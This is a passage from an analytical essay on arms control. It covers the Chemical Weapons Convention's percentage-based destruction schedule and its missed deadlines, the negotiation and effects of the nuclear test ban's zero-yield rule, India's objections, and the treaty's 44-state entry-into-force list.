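Quotas in tonnes would have required the negotiators to know how much each state had. In 1989 only the United States and the Soviet Union admitted to having any chemical weapons, and the Americans had not declared the size of their stock. Negotiators would also have had to decide how to compare amounts of different agents. China proposed multiplying the weight of each agent by its toxicity. Belgium wanted to convert all lethal agents into an equivalent weight of mustard gas, while Mongolia thought such conversions too complicated and preferred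 plain weight within categories. Percentage quotas avoid most of these problems because each state's quota is a share of what it declared. One of the schedule's aims listed in the annex is to apply whatever a stockpile contains.

The steps start small because nobody could destroy much at first. The Soviet Union, for example, had no destruction plant in 1989. The annex gives a state two years to finish testing its first plant, and the 1 per cent due a year later is in effect a trial run. The annex also mentions building confidence early on and gaining experience gradually. As a result, 55 per cent of the weapons may remain until the last three years. The 1989 draft was stricter. It required a state to destroy at least a ninth of its stock in each of nine yearly periods, so two thirds would have been gone by the end of year seven.

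### A large stock and a small one

The table compares two hypothetical members, one that starts with 30,000 tonnes of Category 1 weapons and one that starts with 20 tonnes. It shows the most each may still hold at each deadline.

| Years after entry into force | Minimum share destroyed | Large possessor (tonnes) | Small possessor (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 30,000 | 20 |
| 3 | 1% | 29,700 | 19.8 |
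| 5 | 20% | 24,000 | 16 |
| 7 | 45% | 16,500 | 11 |
| 10 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Up to year three, almost nothing changes for two members that both have chemical weapons. Within 30 days, each must declare what weapons it has and where they are. After that, it may move them only to a destruction plant, and inspectors monitor the stores. A third member with no chemical weapons gains something from the declarations but is still exposed to both, as it was before the treaty.

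Between years three and seven both stocks shrink, but the large one stays 1,500 times the size of the small one. The annex describes the schedule as based on "levelling out", which in the 1980s meant bringing all possessors down to roughly equal stocks some time before destruction was complete. But under uniform percentages, the two possessors' stocks become equal only when both reach zero.

The last three years are the most dangerous for the small possessor. It could burn its 11 tonnes quickly, while the large one must destroy 16,500 tonnes, or 5,500 a year. At that pace, the large possessor falls below 1,000 tonnes, the lower of the French figures for a militarily significant stock, only about two months before the deadline. A cautious small possessor would therefore keep its weapons until the end, as the schedule allows. If it finishes on time and its rival is late, it has nothing while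 the rival still has thousands of tonnes.

Complete disarmament also exposes a state that once had a large stockpile. While it held 30,000 tonnes, a neighbour's hidden 20 tonnes hardly mattered to it. Once every member has supposedly disarmed, those 20 tonnes are the only chemical weapons among them, so inspection matters more as stocks fall.

The rejected plans would have treated the same pair differently. With a ceiling of 1,000 tonnes, France's plan would have let the small possessor expand its stock fifty-fold and the third member build one from nothing. Bush's plan would have let the large possessor keep 600 tonnes from year eight until every capable state had signed. West Germany and Italy suggested that the largest possessors cut their stocks to an agreed level in the first five years, after which all possessors would destroy the rest at an even rate. That would have protected the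 small possessor best, but it would have imposed different duties on large and small stocks. If the agreed level had been 1,000 tonnes, the large possessor would have had to destroy 29,000 tonnes in five years, which, judging by what happened later, no government could have done.

### Twenty-six years instead of ten

Members eventually declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agent (OPCW, 2023). The Arms Control Association's *The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) at a Glance* (2024) lists eight possessors and the dates by which they finished destroying their weapons, except for the United States, which it still showed as unfinished. The United States finished destroying its declared stockpile in July 2023.

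| Possessor | Declared Category 1 stock (tonnes) | Finished |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 40,000 | September 2017 |
| United States | 27,771 | July 2023 |
| Syria | 1,308 | declared stock eliminated |
| India | 1,044 | March 2009 |
| South Korea | 605 | July 2008 |
| Libya | 26.3 | May 2013 |
| Albania | 16 | July 2007 |
| Iraq | unknown | March 2018 |

The two largest possessors had well over nine tenths of the total. India declared over a thousand tonnes and destroyed all of it, which bears on Singh's claim that his government would accept a ban that applied to everybody. South Korea also declared a stock and destroyed all of it, even though North Korea stayed out of the treaty and no timetable among members could have removed that exposure. South Korea was discreet about this, and Nexon's list in *CWC 3rd Review Conference* calls it only "another State Party".

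France, which had wanted security stocks, declared no stockpile. It did declare a former production facility, according to NTI, an American non-profit concerned with weapons of mass destruction.

No possessor met the ten-year deadline of 29 April 2007. Even Albania, which had only 16 tonnes, finished ten weeks late. In a speech published by the Center for Strategic Decision Research, Rogelio Pfirter, then the OPCW's director-general, reported that the possessors had destroyed about 22,000 tonnes, or almost 32 per cent, by the end of that month. They should have destroyed more than that three years earlier. They made faster progress on production facilities. All 65 declared facilities had closed permanently, and their owners had destroyed 42 and converted 19 to other uses.

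Under the annex, a state can ask for more time to meet an intermediate target, but must still meet the next one. If it can't finish in ten years, it must apply for an extension by the end of the ninth year, giving its reasons and a detailed plan. The conference of all members decides, on the council's recommendation. Any extension must be as short as possible and end within fifteen years of the convention's entry into force. In December 2006 nearly all the possessor states received extensions. The United States, Russia and Libya had still not finished when the fifteen-year limit passed on 29 April 2012.

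The United States destroyed its last chemical munition at a plant in Kentucky on 7 July 2023, and the OPCW then confirmed that no declared stockpile remained anywhere in the world. However, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction* notes that many countries accuse Russia and Syria of having secret stocks.

Under Article IV, each state that possesses chemical weapons pays to destroy them, and normally also pays for the inspectors who monitor the destruction. In 1988 the Pentagon expected the American destruction programme to cost 2.7 billion dollars and end in 1997, but it ended in 2023. Russia received foreign help, including money from the United States and Germany. States that had never owned chemical weapons did not have these costs. Thomas Müller found that states accept this kind of unequal burden fairly readily.

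### The complaint about extra time

The treaty's promise of equal treatment looks weaker if powerful states can miss its deadlines without punishment. Albania, South Korea and India had destroyed all their chemical weapons by 2009, but Russia still had a stock in 2017 and the United States in 2023. France had warned in 1987 of this outcome, in which the small possessors had no chemical weapons left and the large ones still did. Since the annex rules out any extension past 2012, the delay after that date breached the treaty.

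At the end of 2011, the conference of members in The Hague let the three late states continue destroying their weapons, but required them to finish in the shortest time possible, name a completion date and report on their progress. Only Iran voted against the decision. The United States met its final deadline, though Nayan (2023) notes in *The Chemical Disarmament and the United States*, an Indian commentary, that the deadline had by then moved a few times.

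The practical defence of the delay is that the weapons were hard to dispose of safely. Pfirter called it a "daunting challenge" to destroy such a stock without harming people or the environment. The treaty forbids the cheap methods of dumping in water, burial on land and burning in open pits, and requires members to put safety first. Before the treaty, the US Army had decided to build plants at the storage sites, eight of them in the continental United States, instead of taking the weapons to one central incinerator. Congress had ordered the Army in 1985 to scrap the munitions it was working through, so it is unlikely that Washington was stalling to keep them.

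States that were late destroying their weapons also got very little military benefit from the extra years. Their weapons were in monitored stores, and the annex bars owners from replacing the chemical fill or the shell casings, so the stocks could only deteriorate. The bans on use and production applied in full throughout. Other members could track progress through annual plans and reports, plus a further report every 90 days during an extension. A late state could still have withdrawn from the treaty on 90 days' notice and kept its remaining weapons, but none did.

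Poorer states also benefited from the leniency. Nearly all the possessors received extensions in 2006, and the 2011 decision covered Libya, with its 26 tonnes, as well as the United States and Russia. But the members had little choice but to be lenient with the two largest possessors. Suspending their rights would have destroyed no weapons, and driving either of them out would have ended inspection of one of the world's two largest stockpiles. A small state without that leverage would have had more reason to fear a penalty, so Iran's objection is fair on this point.

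Even with the delay, the chemical duty compares well with the NPT's disarmament promise, which has no deadline, so nobody can say when the five nuclear-weapon states are late. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, everyone knew what was due in 2007 and how much was missing, and the late states had to account for the shortfall until their stocks were gone. Tannenwald's condition for tolerating a temporary inequality is that its end be in sight. This held for most of the 26 years, even though the end date kept getting later.

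## Banning an act instead of an object: the zero-yield test ban

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention took 26 years to destroy their tens of thousands of tonnes of weapons. A ban on an act can take full effect in a day, since a state complies by not doing it. But such a ban does not remove existing weapons, and states keep what they learned from the act while it was legal. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) shares this advantage and these limits. It applies one rule to every member, and India refused to sign it in 1996 partly because of what that rule leaves out.

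### What Article I forbids

Article I, as printed in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), commits each member not to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". Members must also prevent such explosions anywhere under their control, and must not cause, encourage or take part in one elsewhere. The article does not distinguish between classes of state, set a minimum explosion size or define "nuclear explosion". According to the US government analysis in the Federation of American Scientists' *ARTICLE I*, the United States decided early on that a definition was unnecessary and would probably cause trouble.

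The negotiators relied on a shared understanding that a nuclear explosion involves a self-sustaining chain reaction. When a plutonium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split other nuclei. The material is subcritical if each split causes fewer than one further split on average, so that the reaction dies out, and supercritical if each causes more than one, so that the reaction grows. A warhead uses ordinary explosives to squeeze plutonium until it becomes supercritical. Under the "zero yield" rule, any experiment that does this breaks the treaty, however little energy it releases.

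| Activity | What happens | Under the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Computer simulation | Calculation only | Allowed |
| Laser fusion | Millimetre-sized fuel pellets release energy inside a vessel | Allowed |
| Subcritical experiment | Explosives compress plutonium, but the reaction dies out | Allowed |
| Hydronuclear experiment | The reaction sustains itself briefly, with a very small yield | Forbidden |
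| Full warhead test | The weapon explodes | Forbidden |
| "Peaceful" nuclear explosion | A similar device digs a canal or breaks up rock | Forbidden |

Stephen Ledogar, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate in 1999 that the test ban forbade anything that produced nuclear yield and allowed everything else (Johnson, *Embedding the CTBT in norms, law and practice*). But a subcritical test releases some fission energy, equal to about 0.1 milligrams of TNT according to *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), a study by the German research institute SWP. "Zero" therefore rules out a self-sustaining reaction but not every release of nuclear energy.

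The US government reads the treaty as allowing members to keep designing, producing and altering warheads, and it reads Article I as not restricting their use in war. A member may even prepare a test, as long as it doesn't carry it out. Germany and Sweden tried to ban preparations, but the United States opposed this because it wanted to be able to resume testing if it ever left the treaty. Every member has these freedoms, but they are useful only to the few states with warheads.

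### How the negotiators reached zero

The talks opened at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in January 1994. Rebecca Johnson followed them for a group of non-governmental organisations. Her history for UNIDIR, *Unfinished Business*, describes private meetings in which the five nuclear-weapon states tried to agree on "activities not prohibited", including nuclear explosions small enough to escape the ban. The table compares the explosion size each state reportedly wanted to allow with the number of tests it had carried out by mid-1996, as counted by ORF, an Indian think tank.

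| State | Tests by 1996 | Largest explosion it wanted to allow (TNT equivalent) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,054 | 1.8 kilograms |
| Russia | 715 | 10 tonnes |
| France | 210 | 100 to 300 tonnes |
| Britain | 45 | about 45 kilograms |
| China | 45 | perhaps 500 tonnes |

The American figure came from a safety standard. Engineers rated a warhead safe if an accident, such as a bullet strike, had less than a one-in-a-million chance of setting off a nuclear yield above 1.8 kilograms of TNT. China never officially named a number. Except for Britain, which had depended on the American test site in Nevada since 1962, the states with fewer past tests wanted the treaty to allow larger explosions because they had more left to learn.

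Any of these limits could have been worded identically for all members, but under the NPT only the five nuclear-weapon states could lawfully have tested under it. Non-nuclear delegations understood this, and during 1995 more and more of them insisted that the ban be "non-discriminatory". France and Britain also wanted to be allowed an occasional safety test, perhaps every five or ten years, but they withdrew the idea in April 1995, just before the conference that made the NPT permanent.

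China tested a bomb four days after that conference extended the treaty. A month later President Jacques Chirac announced up to eight French tests in the Pacific. Many non-nuclear governments felt they had given up their leverage for nothing, and they lost what little tolerance they had for allowing small explosions. Meanwhile, the Pentagon was pressing for a yield limit of 500 tonnes.

Two American reports weakened the Pentagon's case. Together they suggested that small tests were more useful for developing warheads than for maintaining them. Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, calculated that explosions of 100 to 200 tonnes would let a state study fusion and partly check new designs for the first stage of a hydrogen bomb. The JASON group of scientific advisers reported on 4 August 1995 that explosions below a kilotonne would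 add little to the safety of existing weapons.

Public anger at France mattered at least as much. Shoppers in several countries boycotted French goods, and protesters poured French wine down drains on television. On 10 August France accepted a text that Australia had proposed in March, and the French foreign ministry confirmed that this meant zero yield. President Clinton committed the United States to a "true zero yield" ban the next day, and Britain followed in September. China accepted the understanding in March 1996, though it still wanted an exception for peaceful explosions, and Russia formally accepted it in May.

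Clinton also had to win over his own weapons laboratories. He promised them a well-funded research programme, called stockpile stewardship, to maintain warheads without testing them. He also promised to preserve the ability to resume tests, and said he would be prepared to leave the treaty if experts could no longer vouch for a warhead that was critical to American deterrence. Russia attached very similar conditions.

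### China's case for peaceful explosions

The NPT had promised its non-nuclear members the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions. The Soviet Union had carried out 124 and the United States 27, by ORF's count, but both gave them up amid doubts about their environmental effects and economic value. China's ambassador, Sha Zukang, argued that a populous developing country short of energy and minerals couldn't renounce a promising technology forever.

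Everyone else worried that a device for moving rock is essentially the same as a bomb. China therefore suggested allowing only the five nuclear-weapon states to carry out peaceful explosions, under international monitoring. India proposed also allowing any member that had already conducted one. This would have included India, which called its 1974 test peaceful, and given it some of the status that the NPT denied it. Iran's draft treaty let any member apply for permission, which would require the approval of four fifths of the members.

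Limiting the exception to the five nuclear-weapon states would have created two classes of member, while extending it to everyone would have given any government a reason to employ bomb designers. A complete prohibition avoided both problems, and China eventually accepted one in return for a face-saving clause. The clause lets a review conference consider peaceful explosions if a member asks, but the conference must agree by consensus, and a single objection can also block the treaty amendment that must follow.

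### What the ban leaves unequal

Once in force, the CTBT would treat the United States, which has conducted 1,054 nuclear tests, the same as a state that has conducted none and has no test data. SWP explains that old test data calibrate the computer models that have replaced testing, and that China's 45 tests used poorer instruments than the American ones. The gap in knowledge between the two countries is therefore larger than one would expect from their test counts. The United States has also carried out 34 subcritical experiments since 1992 and spends between 10 and 16 billion dollars a year on stockpile stewardship.

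The chemical convention's remedy, destruction under inspection, doesn't work for the test ban, because inspectors can't verify that a state has given up what it learned from past tests. Sharing the test data with everyone would treat states equally, but it would also help anyone who read it design a bomb. The remaining way to narrow the gap in knowledge is to restrict how the states that have tested may use what they know, as India asked.

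### India's objection to an "explosion ban"

India's first prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to nuclear tests in April 1954, after fallout from an American explosion sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The nuclear powers later accepted two partial limits that suited them. The 1963 treaty banned tests everywhere except underground, where the United States and the Soviet Union went on testing. A 1974 agreement between the two countries capped underground tests at 150 kilotonnes, and ORF counts 24 Soviet and 13 American tests above that size between 1972 and 1976. Miguel Marín Bosch, the Mexican diplomat who chaired the first year of the CTBT talks, complained that advanced countries ban a weapon or activity for everybody else once they can do without it.

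Arundhati Ghose, India's ambassador, made this a reason for refusing the treaty. In a speech of 25 January 1996, recorded in the United Nations' *Disarmament Conference Hears Further Calls* (1996), she said that extending the NPT had legitimised the possession of nuclear weapons by a few states. She wanted a ban that stopped all states from improving nuclear weapons "without discrimination", including through work that involved no explosion. She later said the draft was only a "nuclear weapon test explosion ban treaty", according to Outlook India's *The scope of CTBT*. India wanted "explosion" removed. Its choice of what to ban was partly self-interested, since it was furthest behind in some of the activities that the five nuclear-weapon states wished to protect.

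Ghose also wanted a date for disarmament, and India's proposals tied the treaty to a ten-year programme for eliminating nuclear weapons. In *Negotiating the CTBT*, she quotes the foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, on the balance that India and others had hoped for when they proposed the NPT. States without nuclear weapons would not acquire them, and states with them would neither refine them nor build more. On that view, a test ban without a timetable left the nuclear states' half of the bargain as vague as before. Ghose is blunter in Green Left's *India blamed, but US continues nuclear proliferation*, where she describes a treaty shaped by the "technological preferences of the nuclear weapons states". India also objected that the final text made India's ratification a condition of the treaty taking effect.

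John Holum, the head of the US arms control agency, replied that the ban would also restrain the leaders by stopping them from pursuing new or advanced kinds of nuclear weapon. The Acronym Institute quotes him as saying that this would "help make nuclear war less likely". The treaty's preamble contains a similar claim, that ending explosions will constrain the improvement of nuclear weapons and end the development of advanced new types. In a speech quoted in Outlook India's *India Spells Out Its Terms*, Holum also called the demand for a timetable a threat that "masquerades as even deeper devotion to arms control".

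Ledogar doubted that India's objections were sincere, and told reporters in August 1996 that India only wanted to keep its nuclear option, according to RFE/RL (1996). The UNIDIR history gives his view some support. India turned down an invitation to chair the group working on verification. It also asked for the timetable as a condition of the treaty's entry into force, although other non-aligned states would probably have backed strong language in the preamble. American intelligence had spotted apparent test preparations in Rajasthan in late 1995, and India tested there in May 1998. Even if India did want to keep its nuclear option, its objections to the treaty may still have been valid.

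### The record since 1996

Holum's side can point to the near-disappearance of nuclear testing. States set off more than 2,000 nuclear explosions in the half-century before the treaty. Since it opened for signature, only India, Pakistan and North Korea have openly tested, and North Korea last did so in 2017. Although the treaty has never entered into force, the five have kept to it with, at worst, very small violations. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports 2012 findings by the US National Academies, which suggest that the limit matters because states give up something useful by forgoing even small tests. Tests below 100 tonnes are useful for safety and for simple low-yield devices, while those between 100 tonnes and a kilotonne can help to improve the designs of more compact weapons.

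But India was right that states would keep improving their nuclear weapons without explosive tests. ORF cites an American plan to spend a trillion dollars over thirty years maintaining and improving the country's arsenal. SWP, which opposes renewed testing, argues that X-ray and laser experiments now show why a weapon works, whereas underground explosions mostly showed that it did. China has doubled its arsenal from 300 to 600 warheads in recent years without an acknowledged test, and may have 1,500 by 2035. The nuclear states have also not committed to a date for disarming. India's ten-year programme would have ended around 2006.

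The best evidence for India's argument that the test ban freezes existing nuclear advantages now comes from Americans who see this as a reason to keep the ban. When President Trump raised the possibility of new tests, Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reported wide agreement among specialists that other countries would test too and use the chance to catch up. SWP likewise thinks China would gain most and the United States has most to lose.

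The ban can restrain the leading nuclear power and still protect its lead, so Holum and Ghose were both largely right about its effects. Ghose's conclusion is harder to defend. Since none of the five nuclear-weapon states would accept a date for giving up its arsenal, the likely alternative in 1996 was more testing by the states that already tested most. India would have kept its own right to test under that alternative, so it had less reason to object to it than most of the non-nuclear states that voted for the treaty.

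### The dispute over very small tests

Since 2019 the US government has suggested in its compliance reports that China and Russia have probably carried out secret low-yield tests. Russia withdrew its ratification of the treaty in 2023 to match the United States, which had never ratified it. President Putin said that Russia wouldn't test unless the United States did first.

On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, point out that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, does the testing, and that it was unclear whether he meant nuclear explosions or missile tests. The energy secretary soon played the announcement down. Trump repeated that other countries were testing, but Admiral Richard Correll of US Strategic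 Command said neither China nor Russia was conducting nuclear tests (Peace and Health Blog, *30 years later*, 2026).

The accusation became specific on 6 February 2026, when Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had carried out a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020 and had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tonnes. He said China had hidden its testing by "decoupling", or setting off the device in a large underground cavity that muffles the shock. Another official, Christopher Yeaw, put the event's magnitude at 2.75. A station in Kazakhstan detected it from about 450 miles away, according to *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026). China denied the accusation and accused the United States of "fabricating a pretext" for testing (JIIA, *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*,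 2026).

Independent monitors could not determine whether the alleged test took place. Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty's provisional organisation in Vienna, said in a statement (CTBTO, 2026) that its network had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart. They were far below the roughly 500 tonnes of TNT at which the network can identify explosions, so he could not say with confidence what caused them. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a pattern of waves that can come from an explosion but also from an earthquake, especially when only one good station has recorded it. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found no conclusive evidence either.

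SWP draws a firmer conclusion from the same signal. It starts from an American estimate of 10 tonnes and multiplies it by 20 to 40, the factor by which a cavity in rock can muffle a blast, to get 200 to 400 tonnes. It argues that this yield is too large for a permitted experiment and so points to a nuclear explosion. The reasoning is partly circular, because the larger estimate assumes that China used a cavity, and the main reason to think it did is the suspicion that it was hiding a nuclear test.

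SWP's other evidence for a cavity is the second signal, which it attributes to the cavity's collapse. The CTBTO's published coordinates put the two events almost 60 kilometres apart, which doesn't fit a blast and the collapse of its own chamber. Locations for such faint signals are very uncertain, though, so a collapse is still possible. A small Chinese test also remains possible, and China's short testing record gives it a motive, but the public evidence doesn't establish that a test took place. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) also describes the charges against Russia as unconfirmed.

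The argument is hard to resolve partly because the negotiators chose the fairest limit, zero, which gives no state an allowance of its own. A violation of a few tonnes is very difficult to prove from a distance. The 500-tonne threshold that the Pentagon wanted in 1995 is close to what the monitoring network can now check, though a state could still have muffled a larger blast to look like a legal one. On-site inspections might help, but they can't begin until the treaty enters into force.

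Meanwhile, the United States is trying to get better at detecting low-yield nuclear tests. On 30 September 2026 the NNSA, the agency that looks after American warheads, set off a chemical explosion underground in Nevada to learn how such tests appear on instruments (NNSA, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) connects the experiment to the allegation against China. A week later, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was pressing China for mutual visits to nuclear sites. China and Russia had both declined the Biden administration's invitation to visit Nevada.

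## Deciding who must ratify first: the test ban's list of 44 states

The test ban's entry rule has kept the treaty, including its on-site inspections, from taking effect for thirty years. Article XIV makes the treaty binding 180 days after all 44 states listed in Annex 2 have ratified it. Of the 179 ratifications so far, 144 come from states outside the list and don't count toward this requirement. The treaty gives every member the same duty, but it gives the 44 listed states a power to delay it that the other 150 or so lack.

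### How the formula works

The negotiators had to satisfy two groups, according to the US government's analysis of the annex, published by the Federation of American Scientists. One group, which included several nuclear powers, wanted the treaty to take effect only after eight particular states had ratified it. These were the five nuclear-weapon states and three "threshold states", India, Pakistan and Israel, which had stayed outside the NPT and either had nuclear weapons or could soon make them. The other group wouldn't accept a list that looked arbitrary or that named only those eight.

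The solution was a list defined by three conditions. A state is on it if

- it belonged to the Conference on Disarmament on 18 June 1996
- it formally took part in the conference's 1996 session
- it appears in one of two IAEA lists, one of states with nuclear power reactors (April 1996 edition) and one of states with research reactors (December 1995 edition).

Israel met the first condition's cut-off date by one day. It joined the conference on 17 June 1996, when the conference decided to expand from 38 members to 61. India and Pakistan were already members.

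The second condition kept Yugoslavia off the list. The country had broken up, and several governments rejected Serbia and Montenegro's claim to be its continuation. The conference kept a Yugoslav seat but let nobody sit in it, so Yugoslavia could not take part in a session. Many states feared that naming Yugoslavia in the treaty would amount to recognising the disputed claim.

| State | Conference member on 18 June 1996 | Took part in 1996 session | On a reactor list | Among the 44 |
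|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, Pakistan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Israel | Yes, since the day before | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yugoslavia | Yes, but the seat was empty | No | Yes | No |
| New Zealand | Yes, since the day before | Yes | No | No |
| Czech Republic | No | As a non-member at most | Yes | No |

Sixteen of the 61 members had no reactor on the agency's lists. Removing those and Yugoslavia leaves 44. The conditions are somewhat relevant, since a country with reactors is more likely to be able to make a bomb. But they produce oddities, such as leaving out the Czech Republic, which ran nuclear power stations, while including Slovakia, the other half of the former Czechoslovakia.

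Because of its neutral wording, the list includes not only the eight states that mattered but also 36 that had already promised, in the NPT or in a regional treaty, not to make nuclear weapons. Carlson (2019), a former head of Australia's nuclear safeguards office, argues in *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* that waiting for states like these achieves little. Three of the 36 (Egypt, Iran and North Korea) have still not ratified, so they could hold up the treaty even if all eight joined.

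### Who insisted on the eight

Early in the talks, most delegations expected a simple rule for bringing the treaty into force. Japan proposed 30 ratifications, Australia and Indonesia 60, and Sweden 40, including the five nuclear-weapon states. France, Russia, Britain and later China wanted the three threshold states bound as firmly as the five. The British ambassador, Michael Weston, objected that a number alone did not guarantee that any of the countries Britain cared about would join. Britain valued the treaty as a way to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

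According to UNIDIR's history of the talks, the governments that pressed hardest had different reasons. China wanted to be an equal among the five and did not want India to gain the same status or become a serious nuclear competitor. Russia had little to fear from Indian tests, but it wanted China in the treaty and may have thought that China wouldn't join without India. Egypt wanted to bind Israel. Pakistan, which tied its own signature to India's, supported whatever rule put India under most pressure. The United States asked only that the five ratify, plus some way of waiving the other ratifications. France later took a similar view, but both governments neglected the question until it was too late, partly because Washington was preoccupied with inspections.

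In March 1996 the British delegation made the purpose of the various lists explicit by suggesting that the treaty wait for every state with nuclear reactors that was "not under a legally binding treaty obligation" to forgo nuclear weapons, which meant the eight. Hardly anyone liked this. Japan and South Africa feared that it would give the three threshold states a recognised nuclear status, and Egypt feared the same for Israel in particular. India and Israel complained that the proposal singled them out, and some of the five did not want to share a category with newcomers. The formula adopted three months later also required all eight to ratify but met less resistance, presumably because it listed 36 other states as well.

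On 28 May the chairman of the talks, Jaap Ramaker of the Netherlands, issued a draft treaty that would take effect only after ratification by the 37 states due to host a main seismic station or a radionuclide laboratory, which analyses radioactive traces, for the monitoring network. He later said he had meant this as a placeholder to force a compromise. But Russia declared itself satisfied, and China and Pakistan endorsed the draft, which left Ramaker little room to change it. On 20 June India announced that it could not subscribe to the treaty, and on 26 June it withdrew its stations from the network, so the draft no longer had a reason to list it. The list of 44 appeared two days later. It included India because India had reactors and a seat at the conference on 18 June, which it could not change afterwards.

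One senior European diplomat nicknamed Article XIV, the entry rule, "Britain's Revenge", but Russia, Britain and China probably would not all have abandoned the treaty over it. UNIDIR's history notes that China's ambassador called inspections and peaceful explosions potential treaty-breakers, compromised on both, and never described the entry rule that way. Ramaker, however, feared that the talks would have to start again if any of the five rejected his first draft.

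### India's complaint about the list

India already opposed the ban for leaving out laboratory work and a disarmament timetable, and the list gave it a separate grievance. In the United Nations' *Press Conference by Permanent Representative of India* (1996), its UN ambassador, Prakash Shah, said that the clause denied India its sovereign right of consent and contained "an element of implied coercion". He also complained that the negotiators had given 44 countries "an unwanted veto". The clause gave India the legal power to stop the treaty but also exposed it to blame for doing so, so both complaints were accurate even though they sound contradictory.

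Shah also said that India had proposed replacing Article XIV with the entry rule of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires 65 ratifications from any states. India could then have stayed outside while the others went ahead, but the negotiators rejected the proposal. In Geneva in July, Ghose had remarked that any countries insisting on India's inclusion "did not want the Treaty to enter into force". That was unfair to most of the delegations, but it is hard to see how the strict rule's sponsors expected India to ratify after June.

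India's objection is legally weak. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 confirms that a treaty binds only states that consent to it, and lets each treaty set its own terms for entry into force. India has not joined that convention, but governments generally treat these two rules as custom that applies to all states. Article XIV places no duty on India. If India refuses to ratify, the states that want the treaty have to do without it. The Vienna Convention does void a treaty that a state accepts under the threat or use of force. Some developing countries wanted this rule to cover political and economic pressure too, but the 1969 conference only condemned such pressure in a separate declaration.

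India had a stronger case when it called the clause unprecedented. The partial test ban of 1963 and the NPT also required ratification by particular states, Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States, but those three had drafted the treaties and wanted them. Article XIV required ratification by India, which had just said it would not sign. The article also provides that, if the treaty is not in force after three years, the ratifying states may meet and agree by consensus on "measures consistent with international law" to speed up ratification. Carlson thinks this wording could allow more than encouragement. A government that had already refused the treaty might reasonably read it as a warning, though the conferences have only issued appeals.

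Shah's remedy would have served both sides better than the clause that was adopted. India could have stayed out of the treaty without being blamed for blocking it, and the treaty's supporters would have had a treaty in force. The list's sponsors would have lost their means of pressing India, but that pressure failed anyway. India told the General Assembly that it would "never sign this unequal treaty, not now, nor later", as quoted by ORF.

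### From Geneva to the General Assembly

The Conference on Disarmament decides by consensus, which allowed India to block the text there. At the session of 20 August, Ghose said that India would not let the conference forward the treaty to the General Assembly in any form (United Nations, 1996). Two days later, according to UNODA, Australia asked the Assembly to take up the test ban and submitted a text identical to the one India had blocked.

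Nobody used the change of forum to amend Article XIV. According to a Conference on Disarmament record, President Clinton had promised in July that the United States would support the chairman's text "without change". The United States had preferred a looser rule for entry into force, but reopening one article would have invited other delegations to reopen others, including those on inspections and peaceful explosions.

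Shah called Australia's move a procedural manoeuvre. He argued that the Assembly had undertaken to endorse a treaty produced by the conference, and the conference had not produced one. He also thought that a matter of peace and security needed a two-thirds majority. On 10 September 1996 the Assembly adopted the text by 158 votes to 3, with five abstentions, which was more than the two-thirds Shah thought necessary. According to Johnson, India, Bhutan and Libya voted against.

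India's complaint about procedure has some force, since its opponents left a forum that worked by consensus as soon as they failed to get it. But an Assembly vote only settles a treaty's text and opens it for signature. At the UN General Assembly's *123rd plenary meeting* (1996), a speaker who described the deadlock in Geneva also affirmed "the right of any State to form its sovereign view". The vote meant India could not block the text, but Article XIV still allowed it to keep the treaty from entering into force.

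### What a number would have done

The chemical convention could enter into force 180 days after its 65th ratification, but no sooner than two years after it opened for signature. It received its 65th ratification in October 1996 and entered into force on 29 April 1997. The test ban received its 65th in September 2000, so under the same rule it would have entered into force in March 2001.

The table applies other rules from the negotiations to the actual pace of ratification, assuming a 180-day wait in each case.

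| Rule | Who proposed it | When the test ban would have taken effect |
|---|---|---|
| 30 ratifications | Japan | 1999 |
| 60 ratifications | Australia, Indonesia | January 2001 |
| 65 ratifications | India, copying the chemical convention | March 2001 |
| 40, including the five nuclear-weapon states | Sweden | Not yet |
| The eight only | Britain, informally | Not yet |
| 65 of the 68 states the IAEA listed as having nuclear capabilities | Iran | Not yet |
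| All 44 | The adopted text | Not yet |

Every rule that requires a certain number of states to ratify includes a date, but no rule that requires particular states does. Iran's proposal was an attempt at compromise because it would have let any three of the 68 states stay out. Nine of them have not ratified, so the treaty would still not be in force under that proposal.

The dates assume that governments would have ratified at the same speed under a looser rule, but some may not have. France and Britain ratified in April 1998 and Russia in June 2000, knowing that the treaty could not bind them until the United States and China joined too. They might have waited under a rule requiring only 65 ratifications, but this would have made little difference to the date, because 66 of the 69 states that had ratified by the end of 2000 had no nuclear weapons.

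A treaty among 66 such states would have added little, though, because nearly all of them had already given up testing along with nuclear weapons when they joined the NPT. Weston is right to that extent. The case for requiring only a number of ratifications is that a treaty can take effect and gain members later. China and France joined the NPT in 1992, twenty-two years after it took effect, although India, Israel and Pakistan never did. The chemical convention's approaching start date also put pressure on the US Senate. The Clinton administration told senators that the United States would lose posts and influence in the new agency if the convention started without it, and the Senate approved ratification days before the deadline. A listed state that delays faces no such loss, because the treaty cannot take effect without it.

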